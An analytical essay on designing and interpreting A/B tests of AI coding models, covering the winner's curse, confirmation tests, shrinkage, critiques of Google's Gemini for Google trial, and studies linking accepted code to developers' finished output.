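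*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) shows why a biased estimate can still lead to a good choice. Suppose the best available candidate would raise acceptances by 3%, but the company picks another whose true gain is 2% and whose measured gain is 6%. The company has overestimated its chosen model by 4 percentage points, but its choice loses only 1 point. In the paper's simulations, picking the candidate with the highest uncorrected estimate kept that loss smallest. When the candidates were similar, however, the uncorrected estimate was a poor forecast of the winner's performance, and cross-fitting gave a better one. Cross-fitting uses part of the data to choose the winner and the rest to measure it, then swaps the two parts and averages the results.

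Berman and colleagues warn that corrections add variance, so a company comparing challengers with a well-tuned current model may no longer be able to tell whether the winner is an improvement.

The cleanest remedy is for the company to test the chosen candidate against the current model again, on a new random sample, and report the new estimate whatever it turns out to be. The final Copilot model had roughly this kind of retest for latency. It cut time to display by 10.82% in one experiment and 11.00% in another, although the two experiments used different clients.

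A confirmation test delays the launch by at least a week, and it may need to be much larger than the original. The Phase 2 test could detect a 10.6% change in acceptances, but confirming a true gain of 3% would take about 12 times as many users. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) calls large-scale replication prohibitively expensive and proposes shrinking the estimates instead. In the simplest form, the analyst assumes that candidates' true effects are centred on zero with a standard deviation τ, and multiplies an estimate with standard error *s* by τ² / (τ² + *s*²). If τ is 2%, a measured gain of 7.4% with a standard error of 3.8% shrinks to 1.6%. Shrinkage requires no extra testing, but the result depends heavily on τ, which a company can estimate only from a good record of past experiments, including the failures.

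A company can also release the winner to everyone except a small random group that keeps the old model for a few weeks. This gives a fresh estimate without delaying the release, but the estimate comes too late to prevent a bad launch.

Most candidates should probably fail, as nearly thirty did at GitHub over the summer of 2025. If thirty candidates equal to the current model had all gone into live tests, there would have been a 53% chance that at least one would show a statistically significant improvement on any given metric. A company that keeps testing and launches the first apparent winner will therefore often replace its model with one that is no better. However, a strict bar may also reject some candidates that are slightly better.

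### Adding up separate tests

The three GitHub releases described earlier raised the acceptance rate by 10.0%, 23.2% and 26.5%, each compared with the model then in production. Multiplying them suggests a total gain of

1.100 × 1.232 × 1.265 − 1 = 71%.

GitHub doesn't make this claim, which would be unsafe because the calculation assumes that April's improvement would still be the same size in November, with different users and a different client. The calculation also compounds the winner's curse. If luck had added three percentage points to each result, the true product would be 59%. *MUSE* (2025) cites Lee and Shen, who found that adding up the effects of only the significant experiments can overstate their total impact.

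For the same reason, the Copilot teams don't compound the 6.77% and 11.00% cuts in time to display from their two phases into a total cut of 17%.

Combining the two phases also increases the uncertainty. For accepted suggestions, the combined change would be about +1.7% ± 12, which gives almost no indication of whether the effect is positive or negative.

To measure the total, a company has to run the newest system against the original one at the same time. That means keeping the old models and client code working, and giving some developers an outdated assistant. The company should also test two candidates side by side if it first tested them in different weeks. If one gained 3% over the control in June and the other gained 5% in July, those results alone don't show that the July model is better.

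### Faults that the metrics missed

In the second of four rounds of Phase 1 experiments, two Copilot candidates met all the quantitative criteria. Staff then tested the candidates further and found duplicated code, overly frequent suggestions and the misplaced insertions mentioned earlier. For example, a developer might add a password field after an email field, and the model would repeat the change elsewhere but put the password field before the email field.

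An average can easily hide a fault like this. If it affects 2% of suggestions and developers reject every one of them, acceptances fall by about 2%, much less than the 9.35% half-width of the interval in the final Phase 1 test. Some developers will also accept the misplaced line and move it themselves, which still counts as an acceptance.

The metrics also revealed faults that staff might have missed. Most of the rejected Phase 1 candidates had visible defects, but most of the rejected Phase 2 candidates failed because of significant falls in accepted suggestions or in accepted and retained characters. A person trying out a model for a few days would struggle to notice that users keep 10% less of its code.

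Staff testing involves judgement, which can favour a model the team wants to launch. The final Phase 2 model still duplicated code in one of the 19 hand-picked cases, as did every other version the Copilot teams evaluated. The teams reviewed the fault, judged its impact limited and shipped the model. They may well have been right, but a company can make such judgements more reliable by giving reviewers unlabelled outputs from both models and asking them to count specific faults. Serious faults found in staff testing should be able to block a model that passed the live test, but good impressions shouldn't be a reason to ship one that failed.

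### Launching to everyone under monitoring

In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, Meta compared GPT-4o's fixes with no AI fixes in the two randomised safety trials described earlier. After training better models, it instead gave each one to all engineers and compared the results with those of earlier periods.

| Start date | Model | Who received it | Actionable comments whose fix the author applied |
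|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2024 | GPT-4o | Random treatment group | 10.71% |
| 22 November 2024 | GPT-4o, with fixes collapsed for reviewers | Random treatment group | 10.53% |
| 18 December 2024 | Llama, fine-tuned on 2,900 examples | Everyone | 16.13% |
| 1 February 2025 | Llama, fine-tuned on 64,000 examples | Everyone | 19.75% |

Meta reasoned that engineers should get the model with the best offline results immediately, instead of waiting for a trial that gives it to only some of them. Unlike doctors after a drug trial, the company can monitor everyone and withdraw a model if reviews slow down. The risk was also limited because authors chose whether to apply each fix, and most fixes had to pass automatic checks before authors saw them.

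The improvement is probably real. The rate barely changed between the two periods with GPT-4o, then rose by more than five percentage points with the first new model. The models' offline scores rose in the same order. Meta's p-values treat every comment as independent, even when one author received several, but a difference this large would probably still be significant if the calculation accounted for that.

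Its size is less certain, because the periods differed in more than the model. The first launch covered Christmas and New Year, when the people at work and the changes they make are unlikely to be typical. The published rates also imply that authors saw a fix for about 59% of actionable comments with the first Llama model and 69% with the second. More fixes could have passed the checks because the fixes were better or because the comments were easier to address, and without a control group in February, there is no way to tell which.

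Monitoring is weakest at detecting moderate harm. Meta's first safety trial found a 5.5% slowdown in review times. Review times could easily change by that much over a holiday, so a before-and-after comparison might miss a real slowdown or blame the model for a seasonal one.

Monitoring alone is reasonable when the expected gain is large, any harm would be obvious and the company can reverse the change quickly. It isn't suitable for choosing between two similar models. Keeping a random 5% or 10% of engineers on the old model would have given Meta a proper comparison while nearly everyone got the new one. VS Code's *MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026) reports that the team collected ordinary usage data and also ran A/B tests through Auto, a setting that chooses the model for the developer. This helped separate the model's effect from differences in who selects it and what they use it for.

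### The decision

If the plan contains a decision rule, the last step is mostly to recognise which situation the results fit. The examples below are for a company that wants more accepted suggestions and will tolerate at most a 5% loss in accepted and retained characters (ARC).

| Result | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gain | Acceptances +4% ± 2, every guardrail within its limit, no serious fault in staff testing | Ship the candidate. If it was the best of many, confirm the gain on a new sample first, or keep a random group on the old model after launch. |
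| Clear harm | Acceptances −4% ± 2 | Keep the current model. Look for a cause that engineers can fix, then test the corrected version on a new sample. |
| Conflicting metrics | Acceptances +4% ± 2, but ARC −7% ± 3 | Don't ship, and don't relax the limit after seeing the result. Check whether the client or prompt explains the loss, as the Copilot teams did in Phase 2, and test again. |
| Inconclusive, wide interval | Acceptances +1% ± 6 | Keep the current model. If a gain of a few percent would be worth having, plan a larger test with a fixed end date. Don't add days until p falls below 0.05. |
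| Inconclusive, narrow interval | Acceptances +0.2% ± 1, every guardrail within its limit | Treat the models as nearly equal on acceptances, and choose on cost, speed or ease of maintenance. |

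## Checking Google's published test across 29,000 developers

In September 2025, Google ran a blind randomised test of two versions of Gemini 2.5 on 29,000 of its developers. The control group had the ordinary model, and the treatment group had Gemini for Google, a version trained further on about a trillion tokens of internal material, including code reviews, bug fixes and records of how developers change code over time. Kini and colleagues published the results in May 2026.

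Most of the developers used the model as an agent in their editor, where it planned a task, edited several files and corrected itself using test results. The larger Pro models accounted for 97% of usage and the faster Flash models for the rest. The results therefore provide little evidence about code completion, for which Google trained the Flash version. The analysis covered seven full working days.

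| Metric | Change with Gemini for Google |
|---|---|
| Iterations per turn | −23.1% |
| Duration of a turn | −8.9% |
| Hunk acceptance rate | +4.5% |
| Line acceptance rate | +4.5% |
| Submitted changes that used the agent | +11–14% |
| Survival of accepted code | +16.8% |

Some of these changes are much larger than the offline results would suggest. Gemini for Google scored 5% higher than ordinary Gemini on SWE-bench Verified, 5% higher on a benchmark of Google's own engineering tasks and 4% higher on internal code transformations. The gain in acceptance is about the same size, but the 23% fall in iterations is much larger. If every iteration had the same chance of finishing the job, raising that chance by 5% would cut the average number of iterations by just under 5%, and a 23% cut would require raising it by 30%.

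Live requests may depend more on internal knowledge than the benchmark tasks do. Kini and colleagues report that the ordinary model needed significantly more turns to get internal build rules and imports right. Another possible reason is that many control developers were probably used to the customised model, which would make the ordinary one look worse than it is.

### The design, step by step

Much of the design is sound. Google assigned individual users at random, ran both models at the same time and included every weekday. Kini and colleagues leave out many details needed to check the rest.

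| Missing detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number of developers in each group | Readers can't check for a sample ratio mismatch or calculate the precision. |
| Definition of an "active" user | If it depends on activity during the test, the model could affect who counts. |
| Unit of analysis | Treating each block of code as independent would make the standard errors too small. |
| Confidence intervals and p-values | A significant gain of 4.5% could have an interval of 4% to 5%, or of nearly 0% to 9%. |
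| Effect size and variance in the power analysis, and when Google did it | Without them, "sufficient power" has no definite meaning. |
| Number of metrics examined | Six good results out of six are stronger evidence than six out of thirty. |
| Choice of the seven days | If the test ran for longer, the analysts could have chosen the days after seeing the data. |
| Prompts, client settings and servers | Engineers may have tuned the agent to one model, or given it faster machines. |
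| Number of control users who got the other model, and how the analysis treated them | Excluding them could bias every metric. |

Google has published some of these details for other tests. Tabachnyk and colleagues report that an experiment with a button that opens Transform Code, a tool that edits code in response to a typed instruction, lasted a month and had more than 10,000 users per group. They also give 95% intervals for an observational study of the same tool. But Google has kept the data from the 29,000-developer test confidential, so nobody outside the company can reanalyse it.

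The prompts and client matter because small changes to them can have a larger effect than a difference between models. *Smart Paste* (Nguyen, Herzog and colleagues, 2025) describes a change to Google's tool for adapting pasted code. Suggestions used to disappear as soon as the developer moved the cursor or scrolled away. Keeping them visible for at least two seconds raised the acceptance rate by 30.4%, nearly seven times the gain from Gemini for Google. If Google's engineers had developed the agent's prompts while using the customised model, the ordinary one would have been at a disadvantage.

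If "iterations per turn" means the agent's internal steps, each step took about 18% longer, because turns had 23.1% fewer steps but took only 8.9% less time (0.911 / 0.769 ≈ 1.18). Kini and colleagues interpret the metric as exchanges with the developer, in which case this calculation doesn't apply.

### What the power analysis leaves open

According to Kini and colleagues, a power analysis confirmed that seven working days was long enough to detect significance for "the majority of key metrics". The results table has six metrics, so a majority could be as few as four. They don't identify the metrics outside that majority, although they report significant improvements in all the critical measures. If two of those metrics had low power, their measured effects are probably exaggerated.

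The word "confirmed" leaves unclear whether Google did the calculation before the test or based it on the observed effects. A calculation based on the observed effects would be uninformative for the reason given earlier.

As a rough check, if Google split the developers equally, the power formula given earlier implies that the test had 80% power to detect a 4.5% change only if the coefficient of variation (CV) was below about 1.4. For an 11% change, the CV had to be below about 3.3.

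Acceptance rates probably meet this condition comfortably. In the earlier ratio-metric example, a test of this size could detect a 1.7% change. Counts of submitted changes vary more, since many people submit nothing with the agent in a given week, but a CV of 3.3 allows for a lot of variation.

An unequal split would weaken these conclusions. With 10% of developers in the control group, the limits would fall to about 0.8 and 2.0. Google might well have chosen a small control group if most developers were already using the customised model, so that fewer would lose it.

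Power calculations also don't explain why the rise in submitted changes is given as a range of 11–14%. The range could be a confidence interval, the results of two ways of counting, or the results for two groups of users, and each would mean something different for anyone planning a similar test.

### Taking a familiar model away

Users in the control group complained that their model felt less capable and was a step backwards in quality. Some looked for ways around the experiment to "restore access" to Gemini for Google. At least some of the control group, and probably many, must therefore have used the customised model before.

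Other evidence also suggests that most of the 29,000 developers had used a customised model before the test. Transform Code runs on Gemini models with extra training on Google's code, and about 36,000 of the 54,000 developers whom Tabachnyk and colleagues studied began using it during 2024. Nguyen and colleagues report that tens of thousands of developers use Smart Paste every day, and it also runs on a small Gemini model trained on Google's code. In the month of the test, Sharma (2025) reported in *Google Mandates Use of Internal AI Models for Coding Tasks* that Google had told engineers to use in-house tools, including Gemini for Google. However, Sharma's report is short and secondary, and neither of the other sources shows which model developers used for agentic coding just before the test.

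Developers who already had Gemini for Google kept it if they were assigned to the treatment group and lost it if they were assigned to the control group. Those who lost it may have been used to leaving the company's libraries out of their prompts, because the model already knew them. Ordinary Gemini would then do worse for them than for developers who had learned to explain the libraries.

Suppose developers accept 100 suggestions a week with ordinary Gemini and 103 with Gemini for Google once they are used to either model, but changing models in either direction temporarily costs them 2. There are four possible histories:

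| Model before the test | Model during the test | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Google | Gemini for Google | 103 |
| Gemini for Google | Ordinary Gemini | 98 |
| Ordinary Gemini | Gemini for Google | 101 |
| Ordinary Gemini | Ordinary Gemini | 100 |

A test on people who already have the customised model compares the first two rows and gives an advantage of 5 suggestions. A test on people who have the ordinary model compares the last two rows and gives an advantage of 1. The lasting difference is 3, the gap between the first and last rows.

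To separate these effects, a company would assign developers at random to one model for a month or so, then randomise each half again for the test. It couldn't rely on the models people had already chosen, because those who chose the customised one may differ in other ways. The drawbacks are that half of the developers would spend the first month on the model the company expects to be worse, and that 29,000 people would leave only 7,250 in each of the four groups.

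Google could use data it already has to divide both groups by how much they used Gemini for Google before the test, then compare the models within each subgroup. If the advantage were much larger among previous users, that would suggest that part of it came from losing a familiar tool, although those users may also do more work that needs internal knowledge. Running the test for longer would also help, because any effect of old habits should shrink as control developers adapt.

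### How the control group's reaction could bias each metric

Old habits and disappointment would mostly exaggerate the advantage of Gemini for Google. But control developers may also have stopped giving the agent difficult work, which would make the advantage look smaller on several metrics because the control group's averages would then cover easier tasks.

| Metric | Control developers keep old habits or judge the model harshly | Control developers stop giving the agent difficult work |
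|---|---|---|
| Iterations and duration | Advantage exaggerated: more corrections and longer turns | Advantage understated: easier tasks need fewer steps |
| Hunk and line acceptance | Advantage exaggerated: more rejections | Advantage understated: easier code is more often right |
| Submitted changes that used the agent | Advantage exaggerated: less use of the agent | Advantage exaggerated: difficult changes no longer involve the agent |
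| Survival of accepted code | Unclear: more rewriting lowers it, but stricter acceptance raises it | Advantage understated: easier code needs less rewriting |

The two reactions could distort the count of submitted changes most, because both shift it in the same direction. If control developers completed the same work without the agent, this metric would favour Gemini for Google even though nobody submitted more changes in total.

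If Google analysed everyone by assigned group, any control users who got the customised model back would have diluted the measured effects, so the true differences would be larger than the published ones. If Google excluded these users, the bias depends on who they were. Excluding heavy users would lower the control group's count of submitted changes and exaggerate the customised model's advantage. If those users also had the most demanding internal work, excluding them would make ordinary Gemini's acceptance rate look better than it should.

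The complaints also show that blinding was imperfect. Developers may have recognised ordinary Gemini by its mistakes with internal imports. Those mistakes are part of the difference under test, so recognising them doesn't invalidate the result, but once developers had recognised the model, annoyance could have affected what they accepted. Kini and colleagues don't report comparable feedback from the treatment group, so we can't tell from the complaints how much happier one group was than the other.

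### Selection in the survival rate

Kini and colleagues define survival as the share of accepted code still present in the final submission. 山下 (2026), in *Googleの社内専用コーディングAI「GfG」、その全容*, a Japanese news article about the version of the paper published in October, describes it as the share of AI-generated lines that remain unmodified after 14 days. These could be partial descriptions of the same measure, but they could also give different results, because a colleague's edit a week after submission would affect only the 14-day measure. A 14-day follow-up would also continue after the test's seven working days, when control developers who got Gemini for Google back could have used it to rewrite what ordinary Gemini had produced.

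Under the first definition, the comparison includes only code that developers accepted. Random assignment makes the two groups of developers alike, but they can still accept different kinds of code, because each model influences what they ask for and what they keep.

Suppose 90% of accepted routine code and 50% of accepted complex code survives, whichever model wrote it. Control developers accept 400 routine lines and 600 complex ones, so 360 + 300 = 660 of their 1,000 lines survive. Treatment developers accept 680 routine lines and 320 complex ones, so 612 + 160 = 772 of their 1,000 lines survive. The treatment group's overall survival rate is 17% higher, almost exactly Google's figure, although the rate for each kind of code is the same in both groups.

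Selection can also hide an improvement. If developers accept ambitious code from the better model that they would previously have rejected, and then rewrite half of it, the survival rate of the model's code may fall even though the model is doing more of their work.

The higher acceptance rate is too small to explain Google's survival result by itself. Suppose both models generate the same amount of code, and treatment developers accept everything control developers would have accepted plus 4.5% more. If 60% of the control group's accepted code survives, and all the extra code does, survival rises only to 61.7%, a relative gain of 2.9%. For a 16.8% gain, treatment developers must have kept more of the same kind of code or accepted a substantially different mix. Either is plausible, because an agent's first answer influences the developer's later requests.

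The acceptance result does rule out one simple explanation, that treatment developers accepted a smaller share of the code and kept only the best of it. If both rates cover the same lines, the share of generated code that developers accepted and kept rose by about

1.045 × 1.168 − 1 = 22%.

The total surviving code would therefore have risen unless Gemini for Google generated at least 18% less code. Kini and colleagues don't report how much each model generated. Measuring surviving lines per assigned developer, with zero for those who accepted nothing, would avoid the selection problem, although more lines are not always better.

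Survival results also depend on how analysts calculate them. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) followed 854,139 lines that coding agents and people had added to 215 open-source projects. They ran 22 analyses across projects for Devin, an autonomous coding agent. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 showed that developers modified Devin's code significantly sooner than human code. When they accounted for similarities between lines in the same project, only 3 did, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. For agents that people supervise, mostly GitHub Copilot, the same choices generally changed the size of the difference but not its direction.

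Google compared two models rather than an agent with people, and it had far more developers than Rahman and colleagues had projects. A 16.8% difference would probably still be significant if the analysis used one value per developer, because an equally split test could detect it even with a coefficient of variation as high as 5. The size of the difference is less certain, because it could depend on whether Google pooled all the lines or averaged over developers.

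### What the test supports

Gemini for Google is very probably better than ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro for agentic coding at Google. Such large differences among 29,000 randomly assigned developers are unlikely to be due to chance. Greater caution by the agent would not easily explain the results either. An agent that proposed less code might have a higher acceptance rate, but developers would probably use it for fewer changes, and both measures rose in this test.

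The agreement among the six metrics is weaker evidence than six independent results would be. Hunk and line acceptance are nearly the same measure, and all six metrics come from the same developers, some of whom had just lost a tool they liked. The benchmarks don't depend on developers' habits, and they show a 4–5% advantage on Google's own tasks, so the live gains are unlikely to come entirely from the control group's reaction to losing the tool.

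Google therefore had good reason to keep the customised model. The published figures may be a fair estimate of how losing it for a week would affect developers who were used to it, but they are a poor forecast of what another company would gain by introducing a customised model. Few companies have a trillion tokens of engineering data or as many libraries that a public model has never seen, and newer general models may have narrowed the gap with customised ones. Kini and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 because their internal benchmark data were most complete for it, although Gemini 3 was already available when they wrote the paper.

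A company planning its own test of a customised model should start with developers who use the ordinary one, and should probably make the test large enough to detect an acceptance gain well below 4.5%.

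## What the results say about developers' output

A/B tests of coding models mostly measure whether developers accept a model's code and keep it. Companies usually want more finished software. After accepting code, the developer still has to save it in a commit and put it in a pull request, which someone has to review and merge. Then someone has to release the merged code, and customers have to use it. Extra code can be delayed or dropped at any of these steps. Google's gains in submissions and survival cover only work that involved the agent, so they don't show whether developers finished more in total.

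### More code than releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is an observational study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers. It measured how activity at each step of development changed after developers adopted AI tools. The study matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many of today's apparent non-adopters may use AI privately. The table gives the changes 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The middle column shows predictions from a model explained below.

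| Measure | Autocomplete | Predicted for autocomplete | Agents that work alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | (starting point) | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +13% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% |

In the model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as reviewing, and neither can easily replace the other. With the values that Demirer and colleagues fitted to the autocomplete results, and no extra human effort, multiplying a stage's input by *A* multiplies its output by

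(0.75 × *A*⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

The stage's output can't rise by more than 59%, however large *A* becomes. When *A* is close to 1, each stage passes on about three quarters of the gain. Lines of code are five stages away from releases, so 4% more code would lead to only about 0.9% more releases. Detecting a 0.9% change would take nearly 200,000 developers per group if releases had a coefficient of variation (CV) of 1, and their CV is probably much higher.

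These figures are rough. AI tends to write wordier code, which could explain part of the drop between lines and commits, rather than a human bottleneck. Developers may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to Docker, a tool for packaging software that doesn't use AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits among its adopters. Some of that rise may be a real benefit of Docker, but the result suggests that the smaller AI effects could partly reflect who adopts the tools and when.

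Customers' use of software grew even less than releases did. The number of new apps rose on three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

Companies' internal records give a similar picture. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times, also an observational design. After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. There was no significant rise in completed projects or in resolved issues, which are tasks that the firm tracks until the code is in use. The estimates rule out an increase in output above 12%, but not one of 5% or 10%, which would still be valuable. The expected time to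 resolve an issue did not change, which suggests that firms were not tackling bigger issues.

Chen and Stratton trace the gap to code review, which took longer and involved more comments and revisions. At the company that ordered developers to double their output, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers to only 1.5 times. According to *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, the share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and reviewers approved many more pull requests without comment. The number of merged changes can therefore rise partly because the company checks each one less carefully.

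### When Claude Fable 5 disappeared

The studies above mostly compare working with an AI tool to working without one. Hua examined what happens when developers who already use AI get a different model, which is also what a model test measures. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US export-control directive cut off all access to it until 1 July. Most of its users moved to Opus 4.8, which scored about 11 percentage points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks.

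This was a natural experiment because the government, rather than developers, chose the dates. Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in those three days with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The outcome was the share of pull requests merged within seven days. If the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, any extra change among the Fable 5 users comes from losing and regaining the model. The assignment wasn't random, though, since the 297 had chosen to try a new model immediately.

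With Fable 5 available, the merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of −1.4 to +4.3. The study had 80% power only for changes of about 4 points or more (the interval's half-width multiplied by 1.43, as before). During the suspension, the affected developers merged about 92% of their pull requests within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only about 8 points. For the study to detect an effect reliably, about half of the remaining pull requests would have had to be merged within a week because of Fable 5.

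Even that understates the problem, because many developers didn't return to Fable 5 after the suspension. It appeared in 82% of the group's pull requests before the suspension but only 27% after. Adjusting for this, Hua estimates an effect of 2.7 points on each pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval of −2.6 to +8.0. The smallest detectable effect on that scale is about 7.6 points, which would require merging nearly every pull request that would otherwise have failed to merge in time.

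Hua's analysis of five model upgrades is more precise but observational, because developers chose when to switch. Among the 1,208 developers who switched, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Detecting a 3-point change in a single upgrade would take about 650 to 1,500 developers, and none of the five had more than 458. Only the pooled result is precise enough to rule out even a small average improvement in the merge rate, although some other change at the same time could have hidden one.

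A merge rate may not rise even if the model is better, for two reasons. Developers had merged about 95% of their pull requests before the upgrades, which left little room for improvement. They were also mostly judging their own work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the author merged 95% of those examined, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge on public GitHub usually means that the author was satisfied, often within half an hour of opening the request. At a company where colleagues review every change, merging might depend more on quality.

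Other measures had more room to improve, but they didn't improve either. About 19% of the pull requests with automated checks failed at least one, and that share changed by +0.3 percentage points after the upgrades (interval −1.4 to +2.0). Hua suspects that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do, so the newer model's extra ability goes unused. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is too weak to support the title *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*. The number of merged pull requests per week changed by +2.4% (interval −4.9% to +10.2%). If the new models had raised it by 5%, the study would have had only about a one-in-four chance of finding a significant increase.

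### The noise in measures of output

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed three trials from 2022 and 2023 in which companies gave a random subset of developers access to GitHub Copilot, which was then an autocomplete tool. The trials included 4,867 developers in total. Using Copilot raised the number of completed tasks, measured as pull requests, by 26.08%, with a standard error of 10.3%.

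| Company | Increase in completed tasks | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27.4% | 12.9% |
| Accenture | 17.9% | 18.7% |
| Unnamed electronics manufacturer | 54.0% | 42.6% |
| Combined | 26.1% | 10.3% |

The combined 95% interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The smallest effect the trials could reliably detect was about 29% (2.8 standard errors), which is larger than the effect they found. The trials are good evidence that Copilot helped the developers who took it up, but weak evidence about how much. Cui and colleagues left out another Accenture trial, in which layoffs had removed 42% of the participants. Including that trial lowers the combined estimate to 21%.

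Part of the noise came from low take-up. Only 8.5% of Microsoft's treatment group signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders five months later raised the share to 42.5%. Soon afterwards, Microsoft ended the trial early because developers in the control group were asking for Copilot. A test of two models avoids the take-up problem because its participants already use an assistant.

But output would still be noisy. Before the trial, Microsoft's control group completed an average of 0.86 pull requests a week, with a standard deviation of 1.49 (a CV of 1.7). By the earlier formula, a one-week test would need about 29,000 developers in each group to detect a 4% change, twice as many people as in Google's whole test. At Accenture the CV was 3.6, so the same test would need about 128,000 per group.

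### Microsoft's 2026 rollout

Observational studies can include far more people than randomised trials, but other causes are harder to rule out. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft's rollout of command-line agents in early 2026. They estimated that engineers who adopted Claude Code or Copilot CLI in the first full week of January merged 24.0% more pull requests over the next four months than they would have otherwise, with an interval of 14.5% to 33.7%. To predict what adopters would have done without the tools, they used the output of engineers who used neither. They also repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier and found a change of −1.1%, close to the zero expected if the method works. This check can't rule out something that affected only the adopters in January, such as a new project with a lot of code to write.

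The same engineers also merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more when they used it on five or more days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues treat this as an association, because people may use agents most in weeks when they have simple changes to make.

The same caution applies to their comparison of the two tools. Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI, and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. The difference is highly significant, but different engineers used each tool, and Microsoft had given Claude Code mainly to particular divisions and individuals. Microsoft also owns GitHub, which makes Copilot CLI.

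In the rollout, the best predictor of whether an engineer would try Copilot CLI in a given week was recent use by colleagues under the same manager's manager. When more than a quarter of those colleagues had used it in the past two weeks, the engineer's odds of trying it were 216% higher than when none had. That would raise a 2% chance of trying it that week to about 6%. The odds were 82% higher when the engineer's own manager used it. Colleagues' influence may explain only part of this pattern, because similar people tend to work together.

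In a blind test of two models, control developers can't adopt the candidate on a colleague's recommendation, but they can still copy a colleague's way of working. Colleagues are more likely to influence the control group in tests that withhold a tool altogether, because control developers can see which tool they lack.

### Developers who won't work without AI

By 2026, even researchers who paid participants found it hard to withhold AI from them. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time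 with AI (from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers' tasks took 4% less time with AI (from 15% less to 9% more).

In February 2026, METR announced that it would redesign the study because it no longer trusted these estimates. More developers were refusing to take part, since they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from taking part.

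Random assignment can't correct for tasks that never enter the trial. Suppose all tasks would take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time by 50% on a fifth of them and by 5% on the rest. The average saving is 14%. If developers keep that fifth out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit. Some developers also failed to finish tasks when they couldn't use AI, and those running several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took.

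METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or nothing. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to join, and the design has less statistical power. Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's impressions. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 2 in March 2026, up from 1.3 a year earlier. METR has tentative reasons to think such estimates are too high, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates.

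A comparison of two models avoids this problem but can't measure the value of having AI. If the candidate beats the current model by 4%, developers might be 30% more productive with either model than without one, or no more productive at all.

### Connecting quick metrics to finished work

Acceptance and survival are reasonable main metrics for a model test because they respond within days, vary less than output does, and measure what developers do with the model's suggestions. Releases also depend on reviewers, managers and customers, so even a large improvement in the model may have no visible effect on them. If two models differ only in how often their suggestions are right, the one whose code developers keep more often is probably better.

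Teams can raise these metrics without helping anyone, as in the earlier examples of showing fewer suggestions and padding completions with comments. A model could also produce code that a developer accepts but that takes a colleague longer to review, which would raise the metric while lowering the company's output. Guardrails catch some of these failures. I would therefore trust a gain in accepted code as a reason to choose a model, but not as an estimate of how much more work developers will finish.

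One way to measure that is a long-run holdout. The small post-launch control group described earlier stays on the old model through several launches, and the company compares the two groups' finished work after six months or a year. This gives the total effect of all the launches, including slower reviews and changes in habits. With a CV of 1, a company that holds back 5% of its 29,000 developers could detect a 7.5% difference in merged changes, or 4.5% if it adjusts for earlier output and the correlation is 0.8. In Demirer and colleagues' model, four launches that each raised the amount of code by 3% would raise pull requests by about 4.6%, which the company could only just detect, even with that adjustment.

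Holdouts are also difficult to maintain. Developers may demand the newer model, as they did in Microsoft's Copilot trial, and the provider may retire the old one. Members of the holdout still work on code that colleagues wrote with newer models. Replacing the holdout's members every few months would be fairer, but would shorten the period over which the company can measure each person.

A company that runs many tests can instead check whether a quick metric, such as the amount of code developers accept, is a good proxy for output. It can look at past randomised tests to see whether the models that raised accepted code also raised merged or released work later. A correlation between developers' accepted code and merged changes isn't enough, because busy people do more of both. The company needs to follow both groups after each test ends and keep them on their assigned models long enough for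 a difference to appear.

Chance can make a useless proxy look good in this analysis. If a test happens to put more of the busy developers in the treatment group, accepted code and merged changes will both appear to rise, even if the model affected neither. The analyst can avoid this by randomly splitting the developers in each test into two halves, then estimating the effect on the proxy from one half and the effect on output from the other. This halves the sample for each estimate, so the company would probably need dozens of large tests, far more than the 8 to 10 per phase that the Copilot teams had for checking their benchmarks.

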